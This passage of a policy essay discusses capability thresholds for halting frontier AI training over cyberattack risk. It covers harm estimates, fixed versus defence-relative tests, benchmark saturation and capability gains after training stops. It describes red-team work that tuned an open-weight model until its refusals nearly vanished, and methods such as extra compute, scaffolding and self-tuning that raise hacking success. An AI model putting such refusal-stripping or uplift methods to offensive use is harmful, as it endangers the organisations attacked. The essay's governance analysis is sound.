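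A halt threshold of $1 billion in extra yearly harm would also be far too low, because the baseline is so large. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, anything that makes criminals 0.2 percent more productive adds $1 billion. The essay *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year* makes this objection and asks whether such reasoning would justify banning ordinary improvements to software. California avoids the problem by requiring the harm to come from a single incident, and Anterola and colleagues accept that their yearly total is a different measure.

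The calculation is more useful for comparing ways of releasing a model. Publishing the model's parameters doubles the estimated harm to $135.8 billion, while limiting access to vetted customers cuts it to $0.32 billion. These figures are guesses, but if they are roughly right, access matters more than a moderate difference in ability. A halt threshold based only on ability would be the same for a secret model as for a freely available one.

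### Several rising thresholds

Anterola and colleagues propose several thresholds instead of one, rising from multi-step operations to autonomous discovery and then to autonomous attacks on hardened targets. A model that reached the lowest threshold would trigger stronger safeguards. States could adapt this design by requiring safeguards at the lower levels and halting training at a higher one.

Separate thresholds would also avoid the ambiguity of company policies that join discovery and autonomous attack with "or". Anterola and colleagues cite TitanCA, a system of cooperating AI agents that found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software. They judge that this passes the discovery level for that kind of software but doesn't show whether AI agents can carry out a whole intrusion.

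The proposed test for discovery sets a lower bar than the capability it is meant to measure. It uses CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must produce working demonstrations of real, publicly catalogued flaws. The best models in the comparison solved about 20 percent. Exploiting a flaw someone else has described is much easier than finding one, so a model could do very well on CyberGym without matching elite researchers. A halt threshold for expert-level discovery would need a test on unpublished flaws.

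The lowest threshold uses The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. Testers would fix the number of runs and the software around the model in advance, and give the model 100 million tokens per run. The threshold would be crossed if the lower end of the exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero.

The interval can't stop the result from depending on one lucky run, although Anterola and colleagues intend it to. Requiring the lower bound to be above zero is the same as requiring one success, so the interval adds nothing. The lower bound is the smallest true success rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. A model whose true rate is zero can never succeed, so a single success rules out zero, however many times the model fails. The 95 percent interval starts at about 0.25 percent with one success in 10 runs and at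 about 0.025 percent with one in 100.

One success is a sensible trigger for safeguards, because it shows that the model can complete the attack. But the chance of triggering the rule then depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 10 percent chance of triggering it in 10 runs and a 63 percent chance in 100. A state that wanted to keep training would ask for few runs, and its rival would ask for many.

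If states wanted evidence of some reliability, they could require the lower bound to exceed 5 percent. That would take at least three successes in 10 runs, which give a lower bound of 6.7 percent, while two give only 2.5 percent. GPT-5.5 would not trigger this rule on OpenAI's result of two completions in 10, which Anterola and colleagues use, but it would on AISI's result of three in 10. The stricter rule would also miss many capable models. A model with a true success rate of 20 percent would trigger it only about a third of the time, compared with 89 percent for the one-success rule.

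The token budget also matters, because success on The Last Ones kept rising as testers allowed more tokens, with no sign of levelling off up to 100 million. States could test at two budgets, one that a criminal could afford and one that only a government would pay for.

This threshold is also only loosely linked to the dollar estimates. By the same calculation, a model that never completes The Last Ones adds $49.9 billion of harm a year, mostly through phishing and other simple crimes. Raising its completion rate to 60 percent adds another $18 billion. Anterola and colleagues say the threshold doesn't depend on these estimates, because the first completion marks a change in what models can do. That change is a fair reason to pay attention, but it doesn't measure how close the model is to causing a catastrophe.

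### Estimates from experts and Bayesian networks

Expert judgement could replace some of these guessed inputs. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built Bayesian networks for nine kinds of attack. Each network combines the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of completing every step and the damage from a successful attack. Murray and colleagues had to get these numbers from experts.

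Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized companies, discussed their answers, and then estimated again. For all nine kinds of attack, the researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts.

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage done, were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplied together, these gaps meant that the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be ten or more times larger than the simulated one. This makes it harder to choose between the three levels, because novice uplift differs from autonomy largely in the number of attackers and attempts, and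 both differ from expert-level discovery in the damage per success.

In the networks, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. More attempts per attacker were never the main cause of the added risk, which seems to count against the argument from autonomy. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would attract the police and require more infrastructure. But they were extrapolating from tests of 2025 models on single hacking problems and software flaws, and those tests hardly measure the ability to run many intrusions at once.

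One result does support expert-level discovery as the ability to watch. In the simulated experts' estimates for attacks on large infrastructure, current AI gave little help with sophisticated exploits, but a model that could solve all the test problems would provide that help and make a successful attack more likely. The GovAI report on worms also identified sophisticated exploits as the bottleneck, using different evidence. However, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and halting training would be a very large decision.

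Jackson and colleagues object to yes-or-no thresholds in general because such thresholds hide uncertainty and can draw attention to rare, novel attacks while ordinary ones become more harmful. Their proposed Bayesian network would improve the estimate, but whether to stop training is still a yes-or-no decision, so the parties would have to agree on a probability at which to stop.

### Which rankings survive

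The ranking of the levels by average harm depends heavily on how many attacks skilled groups attempt. In the model by Anterola and colleagues, low-skilled attacks add far more harm than elite ones. But if the two most skilled tiers made 55 percent more attempts at their usual success rates, they would add as much harm as the low-skilled attacks. A tenfold increase in elite campaigns would put elite attacks ahead even if the estimate of existing elite harm is ten times too high. Autonomy could plausibly bring such an increase if the AI were also as skilled as the people it replaced.

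The ranking of the levels by their chance of causing an extreme event is more robust. The invented example gave novices no chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, which understates the risk because a novice could get lucky, as the Colonial attackers did. If one in a million novice successes did that much damage, 100,000 extra successes in a year would create a nearly 10 percent chance of such a disaster.

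Experience suggests that the real chance is much lower than one disaster per million successful attacks. The model's starting values imply more than ten million successful low-skilled attacks a year. At one disaster per million, these would cause about ten disasters of that size every year, but no low-skilled criminal is known to have caused even one. Suppose there have been 100 million such attacks over a decade. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate is then probably below three disasters per 100 million attacks, so 100,000 more successes a year would add at most a 0.3 percent yearly chance of a disaster. Even if that attack count is wrong by a factor of ten, novices would be no more likely to cause a disaster than the ten elite campaigns in the example.

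This ranking could be wrong if AI leads beginners to attack infrastructure they would previously have left alone, or gives them an exploit that spreads by itself. In the second case, the danger would come from the model's expert-level discovery. The ranking is also less certain at California's $1 billion figure, which a lucky attack on an important company could reach more easily.

Neither expert-level discovery nor autonomous attack is reliably more dangerous than the other. A model that runs a thousand intrusions against badly protected companies may do either more or less damage than a single worm with an elite exploit, depending on the targets. If campaigns share an exploit, greater autonomy makes the bad years worse without making them much more common. A model with both abilities is at least as dangerous as a model with only one, whatever inputs are assumed.

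Expert-level discovery is probably the better single guide to damage on the scale of NotPetya or worse. Attackers could easily make malware spread automatically long before modern AI, so a model that supplied only the exploit could make such an attack possible. An autonomous model without new exploits would mostly be limited to targets with old flaws or leaked passwords. Some of those targets, like Colonial, matter a great deal, but an attacker would have to bring down many at once to cause harm on the scale OpenAI describes.

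## Whether the threshold should be fixed or move with defences

The damage a model can do depends on the defences it meets, which change whenever a software maker issues an update. A *fixed* threshold is a task that stays the same despite these changes, such as producing a working exploit against one listed version of a browser. A *relative* threshold depends on how the model compares with current defences. A model might cross it by helping attackers more than defenders, or by raising expected harm above an agreed amount. If defences improve, a model that has crossed a relative threshold can drop back below it, which cannot happen with a fixed threshold.

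### How current wordings mix the two

Most company thresholds depend partly on the state of defences, even though they look fixed. OpenAI's Critical level refers to "hardened" targets without giving a date or a version, so it becomes harder to reach as products improve. Meta's discovery level covers only "current" popular software, and a flaw counts only if the model can exploit it before defenders find and patch it. A model could therefore fall below that level without losing any ability, because defenders had become faster. The Frontier Model Forum notes that abilities considered advanced today may later be an ordinary part of defence.

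Google DeepMind's level is more explicitly relative, because it counts the additional expected harm from a model. But it doesn't specify a year or set of tools as the baseline.

OpenAI does give a year for its comparison, which is with the tools of 2021. This keeps the attacker's alternatives fixed while the targets' defences improve. The framework also says that Critical abilities in general create a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent". Taken literally, this means that only the first model with such an ability could be Critical, because it would set the precedent for the second. OpenAI surely doesn't mean this, but a government that wanted to keep training might argue it.

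OpenAI's standard also depends on what other developers have released. When its advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the existing risk from other companies' models at the same level. A separate clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a competitor's unsafe release. Both provisions are reasonable for one company deciding about one model, since withholding it prevents little harm if criminals already have an equivalent.

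But small increases in harm compound if each new model is compared with the current level. Suppose a rule lets each developer release a model that raises the existing level of harm by no more than 5 percent. Ten releases that each add the full 5 percent would raise harm by 63 percent without breaking the rule. A treaty could avoid this by comparing every model with the same fixed baseline, with no advanced AI in it.

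### A browser broken in June and repaired in July

AI models already find flaws that browser makers then fix. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks and wrote an exploit for a Firefox flaw that is now patched.

Suppose a treaty halts training when a model can break a leading browser. In June, a model breaks the current release. The browser's maker patches the flaws, and the same model can't break the July release. Whether the model is still over the threshold depends on how the treaty is worded.

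If the treaty lists the June release by version number, the model is still over the threshold after the release has been patched. Anyone can repeat the test on a stored copy, and the halt continues even if nobody uses that release any more. The test also becomes easier with time, because a later model can use the public patches to identify the flaws in the June release and work out an exploit. By August, the test measures the use of known flaws rather than the discovery of new ones, although its wording hasn't changed.

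If the treaty refers to the *current* release, the model drops below the threshold in July and stays there until it finds another way in. But one failed attempt is weak evidence that the model can't break in. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of breaking each release, and the maker issues a new one every month. If the attempts are independent, the model has a 74 percent chance of failing at least once within six months. A government that wanted to resume training could keep testing until the model failed. Requiring three failures in a row would cut the chance to about 3 percent.

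If a threshold is based on whether attackers gain more than defenders, the same model can fall on either side of it depending on who had the model first. If only the browser's maker had it, the maker fixed the flaws before anyone could use them, and defenders gained. If criminals had it too, they could attack until the patch arrived.

A threshold based on expected harm depends mainly on how many machines still run the June release. Suppose two countries each have a million machines with the browser. In one, 98 percent install the July release within a month, leaving 20,000 exposed. In the other, 60 percent do, leaving 400,000. Hospitals and utilities in the second country may have good reasons to update slowly. A computer that controls a water plant can be hard to take offline, and an update that breaks it could do more immediate harm than a hacker.

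| Wording of the threshold | After the patch, in a country that updates quickly | After the patch, in a country whose hospitals and utilities update slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the listed release | Still crossed | Still crossed |
| Breaks the current release | No longer crossed, until the model finds a new flaw | The same, although many machines are as vulnerable as before |
| Helps attackers more than defenders | Probably no longer crossed | Probably still crossed |
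| Raises expected harm above a set amount | No longer crossed once the old release is rare | Still crossed, perhaps by a wider margin |

The margin could be wider because a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, which can make machines without the patch easier to attack. ExploitBench tests how well models can use this information, using 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the flawed code and the patch, and has to build an exploit. OpenAI made a newer version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 39.0 percent on the newer version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 percent.

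### The race between patches and attacks

Some of the companies building these models say that defenders have months to prepare. In late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. The letter says there is "a limited window" to strengthen defences before AI-enabled attacks become far more common and sophisticated, and names hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, describes the defenders' advantage as meaningful but potentially temporary. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models they want defenders to use, but governments have given similar warnings. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence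 alliance of five English-speaking countries, also spoke of months rather than years.

Defenders seem to be finding flaws quickly. Martin quotes Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that major technology providers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. But a fix protects only machines that have installed it, as WannaCry showed.

Once a patch is public, the period of danger for an organisation is roughly:

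days exposed = days to install the patch − days attackers need to build an exploit

An organisation is safe from an exploit if it installs the patch before attackers have built the exploit. As an invented example, suppose AI cuts the time to build an exploit from ten days to one. A hospital that takes 30 days to install patches was exposed for 20 days and is now exposed for 29. A bank that takes seven days used to be safe and is now exposed for six. Faster exploits therefore make the hospital somewhat worse off, but they make a bigger difference to the bank, which used to patch in time.

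The formula leaves out zero-days, which a model can now also build quickly. Astra took less than two days in each of OpenAI's tests on a browser and an operating system.

The most reassuring evidence comes from Britain's NCSC, whose *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* found that good security practice could have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks of the autumn. Martin adds that AI is leaving organisations that neglect the basics less margin for error. On this evidence, defences can catch up, at least with the tools attackers were using in 2026.

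But those tools mostly ran cheap models, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since beaten a simulated network that followed many recommended practices. The agency's advice also became more demanding a week after its reassuring finding. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency now wants organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. Few hospitals could patch every system that quickly. The open letter accepts that some systems can't be patched without disrupting essential services, and asks their operators to add other protections and check that they work.

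Slow patching is a problem in rich countries too. NCSC's *UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that finds old weaknesses. A relative threshold could therefore differ between a bank and a hospital in the same city, and a treaty would have to specify whose defences count.

### How fixed tests age

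A fixed threshold avoids these disputes about defence, but the tests behind it quickly become too easy. In August 2025 GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the solver breaks into practice targets to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By September 2026 OpenAI had retired two tests it had used to assess the High level, its internal capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench, because they had become saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to separate a strong model from a stronger one.

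Ben Asher and colleagues say that Claude's success rate doubled on two other benchmarks, in six months on Cybench and in four months on CyberGym. At the faster rate, models would go from 20 percent to 100 percent on a test in a little over nine months, after which the test could no longer measure improvement.

Models can also pass because they have memorised the answers. Astra scored 100 percent on the original ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort, and OpenAI thinks exposure to old flaws may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one, made public in 2024, and used it to take control.

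OpenAI built the newer version to get around this problem, and the two sets of results are strikingly different.

| Model | Original ExploitBench | Flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

Astra scores about a quarter higher than Sol on the original test, but seven times as high on the newer flaws. Both models would have crossed a 75 percent threshold on the original test, but neither would have crossed it on the new one. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may be harder and the original test gives credit for partial progress, whereas OpenAI describes its newer results by how often a model gained full control. Sol's 5.5 percent amounts to only about one of the 20 newer flaws, so a little luck would change it a lot.

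Keeping test material secret prevents memorisation, but a model may still be too good for the test. SRE-Bench uses 19 privately written programs to measure how well models can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0 percent of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2 percent within four, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement in Astra's successors.

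Harder tests stay useful for longer. Irregular's FrontierCyber uses real products with no planted flaws and sorts its challenges into four tiers. Irregular found that Astra solved 63 percent of the easiest tier and Sol solved 14 percent, but neither solved anything in the hardest. A threshold based on the hardest tier would still be useful, at least until a model starts to pass. Because real products keep changing, Irregular tested both models on the same snapshot of the benchmark. States would have to freeze their test in the same way to compare results from different months.

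### Checking the threshold and ending the halt

The argument for a fixed threshold in a treaty is that both sides can check it. Two governments that distrust each other can still agree on a list of targets, a scoring rule and a token budget, and a model then either meets the threshold or does not. The Frontier Model Forum finds a similar trade-off in company policies: estimates of risk come closest to what matters but are hard to make reliably, while abilities are easier to measure but less directly tied to danger.

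But a fixed threshold doesn't show when a halt should end. A model that broke the June browser will always be able to break it, however well every hospital defends itself. Governments would then have to keep the halt permanently or make a political decision to end it, probably when the pressure to resume was strongest. Under a relative threshold, the halt ends once defences have improved enough, which gives governments a reason to spend money on defence.

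The weakness of a threshold that moves with defences is that the parties must agree on how well defended they are. The open letter suggests measuring progress by how many organisations have protection, how quickly they contain attacks, and whether fixes work. These are sensible measures, but a government has strong reasons not to share the data, since a list of hospitals that haven't installed a patch, for example, would show attackers which hospitals are vulnerable.

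Governments could manipulate the figures in either direction. A government with a leading AI industry could report that its power companies were ready, or offer only the best of them for inspection, so that training could resume. One that was behind in AI could delay its own repairs, because its weakness would keep its rival's halt in force. The first kind of cheating would expose the government's own hospitals to stronger models. The second would leave them exposed only to models that already exist, so it may be more tempting.

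The treaty would also have to specify whose defences count. Requiring every party to be ready would let the slowest country block training from resuming, while requiring only an average level of readiness would leave that country with most of the risk. The open letter asks governments to fund defence at essential services that can't afford it. A treaty could also ease the problem by making the countries that most want to resume training pay for repairs in the others.

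### A fixed test with scheduled revision

States could get much of the benefit of both fixed and moving thresholds by using a fixed test to start a halt and a condition relative to defences to end it. The test would list particular products and versions, and the parties would replace them on dates set in advance. Models have reached top scores on benchmarks so quickly that yearly revision would probably be too slow, and every six months seems more realistic.

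The dates need to be in the treaty because a revision made under pressure looks like an excuse. OpenAI may have had good reasons to revise its framework just as Astra neared the Critical level, but if a state did the same, a rival government would assume the state was moving the threshold to keep its model from crossing it.

Each revision would also have to keep the threshold at about the same difficulty. The parties could run an agreed older model on both versions of the test and use its scores to convert the old pass mark into a new one. If GPT-5.6 Sol were that model and the old pass mark were 78.5 percent, the new one would be 5.5 percent. A reliable conversion would need several older models and far more than 20 flaws. If an older model had memorised part of the old test, its old score would overstate its ability and distort the conversion.

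A revision to the threshold shouldn't be able to cancel a halt that has already begun. Otherwise a government that wanted to resume training would argue for harder targets at every meeting, and could get its way without any improvement in defences. The halt should end only when defences meet a separate condition. For instance, states could require that 95 percent of listed essential services install urgent patches, or put other protections in place, before the halted model can turn those patches into exploits. Testers can measure how long the model takes in a laboratory, but inspectors would have to verify how long the services take, perhaps by choosing a random sample of hospitals and power companies at short notice and keeping the names secret.

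If the parties can't agree on a revision by the due date, the old test should stay in force. Newer models pass old tests more easily, so a deadlock would leave the threshold too low rather than too high. The government most eager to train would then have the most reason to agree on a new test.

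## Capability gained after training stops

After a halt on training, users can still make the strongest existing models more capable. They can let a model work longer on each attempt, give it better tools and memory, run several copies together, tune it for hacking or remove its refusals. Testers use much the same methods before a halt, but attackers can keep trying them for as long as the halt lasts. A model that tested below a threshold could therefore cross it a year later, even if nobody had trained a stronger one.

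### More computing per attempt

AISI estimates the longest hacking task, measured by the hours an expert would need, that a model completes four times out of five. Its tests allow only 2.5 million tokens per task. This cap keeps results comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what models can do.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the tasks that the best models it tested could complete from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. No model in those tests finished The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A government that allowed only 10 million tokens and counted only completed attacks would therefore have recorded every model as failing.

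The extra computing is cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on joint work with Irregular, reports that runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent at 50 million. The larger token budget alone would take that model past any threshold set between those two rates.

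Each equal gain costs twice as much as the one before. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test that covers the work from finding a flaw onwards, also found diminishing returns overall, but some models still gained a lot. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 11.0 to 19.2 percent when the spending limit per task went from $5 to $10.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports that all ten models tested on 71 short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a multi-step challenge, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 probably lacked the skill to go further, while Mythos Preview was already completing a large share of the steps. More computing therefore seems to help most when a model has the skills to go further but not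 yet enough tokens to use them.

### Better tools, memory and teamwork

To measure what scaffolding contributes, researchers have to keep the model the same and change only the software around it. Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues did this in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), using 33 hacking challenges and a mid-range model from Alias Robotics, the company where most of them work. The model solved 7 challenges with the weakest of five scaffolds and 15 with each of the two best.

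Part of that gap comes from computing, because the weakest scaffold stopped each run at $10 or 100 turns. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which tested agents on general computing tasks, found that most of the difference between scaffolds disappeared when the agents had more time. The benefit of a good scaffold is thus partly that it needs less computing to get the same result. In the hacking study, the two best scaffolds solved the same number of challenges, but one cost $1,713 and the other $5,122. Measuring the gains from better tools and from more computing separately and then adding them together would be a mistake.

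Stronger models may need scaffolding at least as much as weaker ones. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested models on general assistant tasks and found that the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would need scaffolding less. The choice of scaffold changed that model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points.

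Better memory can also make a large difference. Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can consider at once, so AISI has the model summarise its earlier work and continue from the summary. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an agent received a digest of the attack routes it had mapped, with the best ones identified using game theory. Its success rate on a cyber range rose from 20.0 to 42.9 percent.

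The evidence for teams of agents is weaker. Four agents with different scaffolds solved a combined 17 of the 33 challenges when they worked separately and 19 when they shared their findings. The two extra challenges could easily be luck, but sharing also cut the cost from $7,322 to $5,480. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget among parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the model's changes to its environment persist. An intrusion is such a task, so extra agents may help more with searching software for flaws than with intrusions.

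### Tuning a finished model

Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested how far an attacker could improve the open-weight model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with real expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

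They then trained it on 264 hacking challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and it still failed every cyber range unless it had hints. Most of its failures came from mistakes that had little to do with hacking, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early, although OpenAI had already trained it extensively in these skills. This is decent evidence that hacking-specific tuning can't make a weak agent capable. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which make fewer of those mistakes and might gain more from specialised practice.

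Cheaper methods did better on an older model. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight coding model that solved 58 percent of a set of school-level hacking challenges on its first attempt. With less than $36 of computing and no outside help, they raised that rate by more than 40 percent, to above 81 percent. Having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure worked best. Fine-tuning it on 33 of its own successful attempts also helped, although too much fine-tuning made its attempts less varied. The challenges were easy, and some of the gain came from allowing retries.

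Removing refusals lets more people use the skill a model already has, though it adds no new skill. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Its developer, Moonshot, has since published the parameters. AISI points out that after such a release the developer can't withdraw the model or monitor private copies. Testers can remove the refusals before they test, so that the results include everything an attacker could gain by removing them later.

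### Which levels move most

Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from targets that retain the effects of his earlier attempts. Someone looking for a flaw in a browser can work on his own copy, fail a thousand times unnoticed, and tell at once when an exploit works. Someone attacking a live company may be locked out of an account after a few wrong passwords. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their tuned model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75 percent on the professional set. They thought this might be feasible for a well-funded attacker searching public code, but would probably deter one trying to stay hidden on a live system.

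Expert-level discovery is therefore likely to improve most during a halt. Autonomous attack will probably improve more slowly, although an attacker who can copy the target's systems can rehearse on the copy first.

Novice uplift depends mainly on whether a beginner can afford the better results. Ten times the computing for one of AISI's short challenges would cost around $100, which many beginners could pay. Ten times GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy would be $1,680, which is a lot for a beginner to risk on one attempt, but a state could pay for thousands of attempts. The same model could therefore be below a threshold when a criminal uses it and above it when a state does.

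Falling prices would narrow that gap. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a general index of AI ability has been falling about 73-fold a year. At that rate, the $1,680 attempt would cost $23 a year later. But part of the fall comes from newly trained models that are smaller and cheaper to run, so the rate during a halt would depend on whether developers could still train such models.

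### Allowing for later gains in the test

The simplest remedy is to fix the token budget and the tools, so two governments testing the same model should get similar results. But a small fixed budget can hide how fast models are approaching the threshold. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the length of tasks that models could complete in AISI's tests doubled every 67 to 91 days with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, but every 40 to 50 days with 50 million.

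Testing with the strongest known set-up avoids that problem but has no obvious stopping point. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more computing power still lets a model reach harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. None of their ten models had slowed that much on the short challenges, so a treaty with this rule would also need a spending limit. The strongest known set-up may also be weaker than what a state's hackers have built in secret.

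Governments could also retest existing models, perhaps every six months, with any tools that had appeared since the last test. This would catch improvements nobody predicted, but only after attackers had been able to use them.

The remaining remedy is a safety margin. Training halts at a capability level below the one governments fear, and the gap equals the gain they expect after training stops.

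### A worked margin

Suppose governments want to halt training before anyone has a model that succeeds 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours. They test models with 50 million tokens per attempt, but expect serious attackers to use up to 500 million during the halt.

In AISI's results for the best models, 20 times as many tokens made the tasks 7 times as long. If that pattern continues, the gain from 10 times as many tokens is:

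10^(log 7 ÷ log 20) ≈ 4.5

The halt should then begin when a model can complete tasks of about 9 hours at 50 million tokens, because 40 ÷ 4.5 is roughly 9.

| Assumed gain in task length from ten times the tokens | Where the halt begins |
|---|---|
| None, because the model has levelled off | 40 hours |
| 4 times, as for the single model that went from 40 minutes to 4 hours | 10 hours |
| 4.5 times, as for the best models | 9 hours |
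| 10 times, if task length grows in proportion to tokens | 4 hours |

The range from 4 to 40 hours shows how uncertain the margin is. The last row is plausible because AISI describes the computing a task needs as roughly proportional to the time it takes a person. The 14-hour estimate is also uncertain. The longest task in AISI's earlier account of these tests took 12 hours, so the estimate may exceed the length of any task the models attempted. Nobody has published a measurement of the effect of going from 50 million to 500 million tokens on these tasks. The calculation also leaves out better scaffolding, which overlaps with the gain from tokens but could add to it.

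A margin of 4.5 times would start the halt only three or four months earlier, if task length keeps doubling every 40 to 50 days. That seems a small loss of training time, but AISI's estimate of 14 hours is already above the 9-hour trigger, and the Astra models are stronger than the ones it was based on. Governments that chose this margin would have to halt immediately or decide that the capability they feared was well beyond a week of expert work.

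A tenfold allowance is also small for a state. At AISI's prices, a thousand times the tokens would cost around $10,000 per attempt, which an intelligence agency could easily pay for an important target. If the same pattern held at that scale, the model could complete tasks about 90 times as long, and the halt would have to begin at a task length of under half an hour. The pattern may well not hold, since Mythos Preview levelled off on The Last Ones. But the evidence doesn't support any particular margin against an attacker with that much money, so a treaty would need scheduled retests as well.

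### What counts as training

A treaty that banned only pretraining would not cover much of the work that makes a model good at hacking. The runs that OpenAI held back in the summer of 2026 were reinforcement learning. A later version of Mythos Preview also did better than the first on AISI's ranges. It had the same name and was not a new release, so a developer might argue that it was not a new model.

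The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed a treaty with a separate limit for *post-training*, the tuning that follows pretraining. Ruiloba Portilla explains that the treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and post-training above 10²³. These limits are based on the amount of computation rather than hacking ability, but a halt based on capability could also set a separate limit for post-training.

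The limit would catch expensive tuning but not cheap tuning. Wei and colleagues used one H100, an AI chip that can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, for eight hours. That is at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/3,000 of the limit. At the same rental price, a million dollars would buy at most 8 × 10²³ operations, and in practice perhaps a third of that, so the well-funded attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagined would probably exceed the limit.

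Banning all tuning would go too far, because developers also use it to teach models to refuse harmful requests and resist newly discovered jailbreaks. A treaty could instead count every change to a model's parameters as training, but allow changes that don't improve the model's score on the agreed hacking test. The model would have to be tested with its refusals disabled, since otherwise a developer could hide a gain in skill by training it to refuse the test's tasks.

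The treaty should compare models at equal cost as well as at equal tokens. A halt on "more capable" models would seem to allow a smaller model that only matches the halted one at equal tokens, even if it costs a tenth as much. But an attacker with a fixed budget could give the smaller model ten times the tokens, which would use up the whole margin in the example.

### Whether to limit the running of models

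Even a broad definition of training leaves out scaffolding and running a model for longer, which don't change the model's parameters. Running an existing model for longer can partly replace training a better one. On a test of science questions, Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model needs about 25 times as much computing when it runs to match one trained with ten times as much computing, though the token counts in the example, 111,300 and 1.6 million, differ by a factor of only about 14. A state could afford either increase for important targets. But the models with more training scored higher at any given budget, and the weaker ones eventually stopped improving, so a halt on training would still hold back the best results.

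Running a model at large scale can also prepare for the next round of training. During a halt, a state could have its best model work on hacking problems, keep the successful attempts, and train on them once the halt ended. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for this are in place, although public data can't show whether developers are doing it.

A general limit on running models would heavily burden businesses that use AI for ordinary work and defenders who need long runs to find flaws before attackers do. A narrower rule could cover only offensive hacking, and forbid anyone to use more tokens on a target than the margin allows for (500 million in the example). All runs against the same target would have to count together, because otherwise an agency could divide one large attempt into ten small ones. Supervised work on a defender's own software could be exempt.

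OpenAI set some precedent for controlling how a developer runs a model when it applied its safeguards to all internal use of Astra with tools and paused work that didn't comply. But OpenAI controlled the computers that ran Astra. Nobody has that control over an open-weight model, so the margin for such a model would have to cover whatever the richest likely attacker might spend.

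## What rival states could observe without access to each other's models

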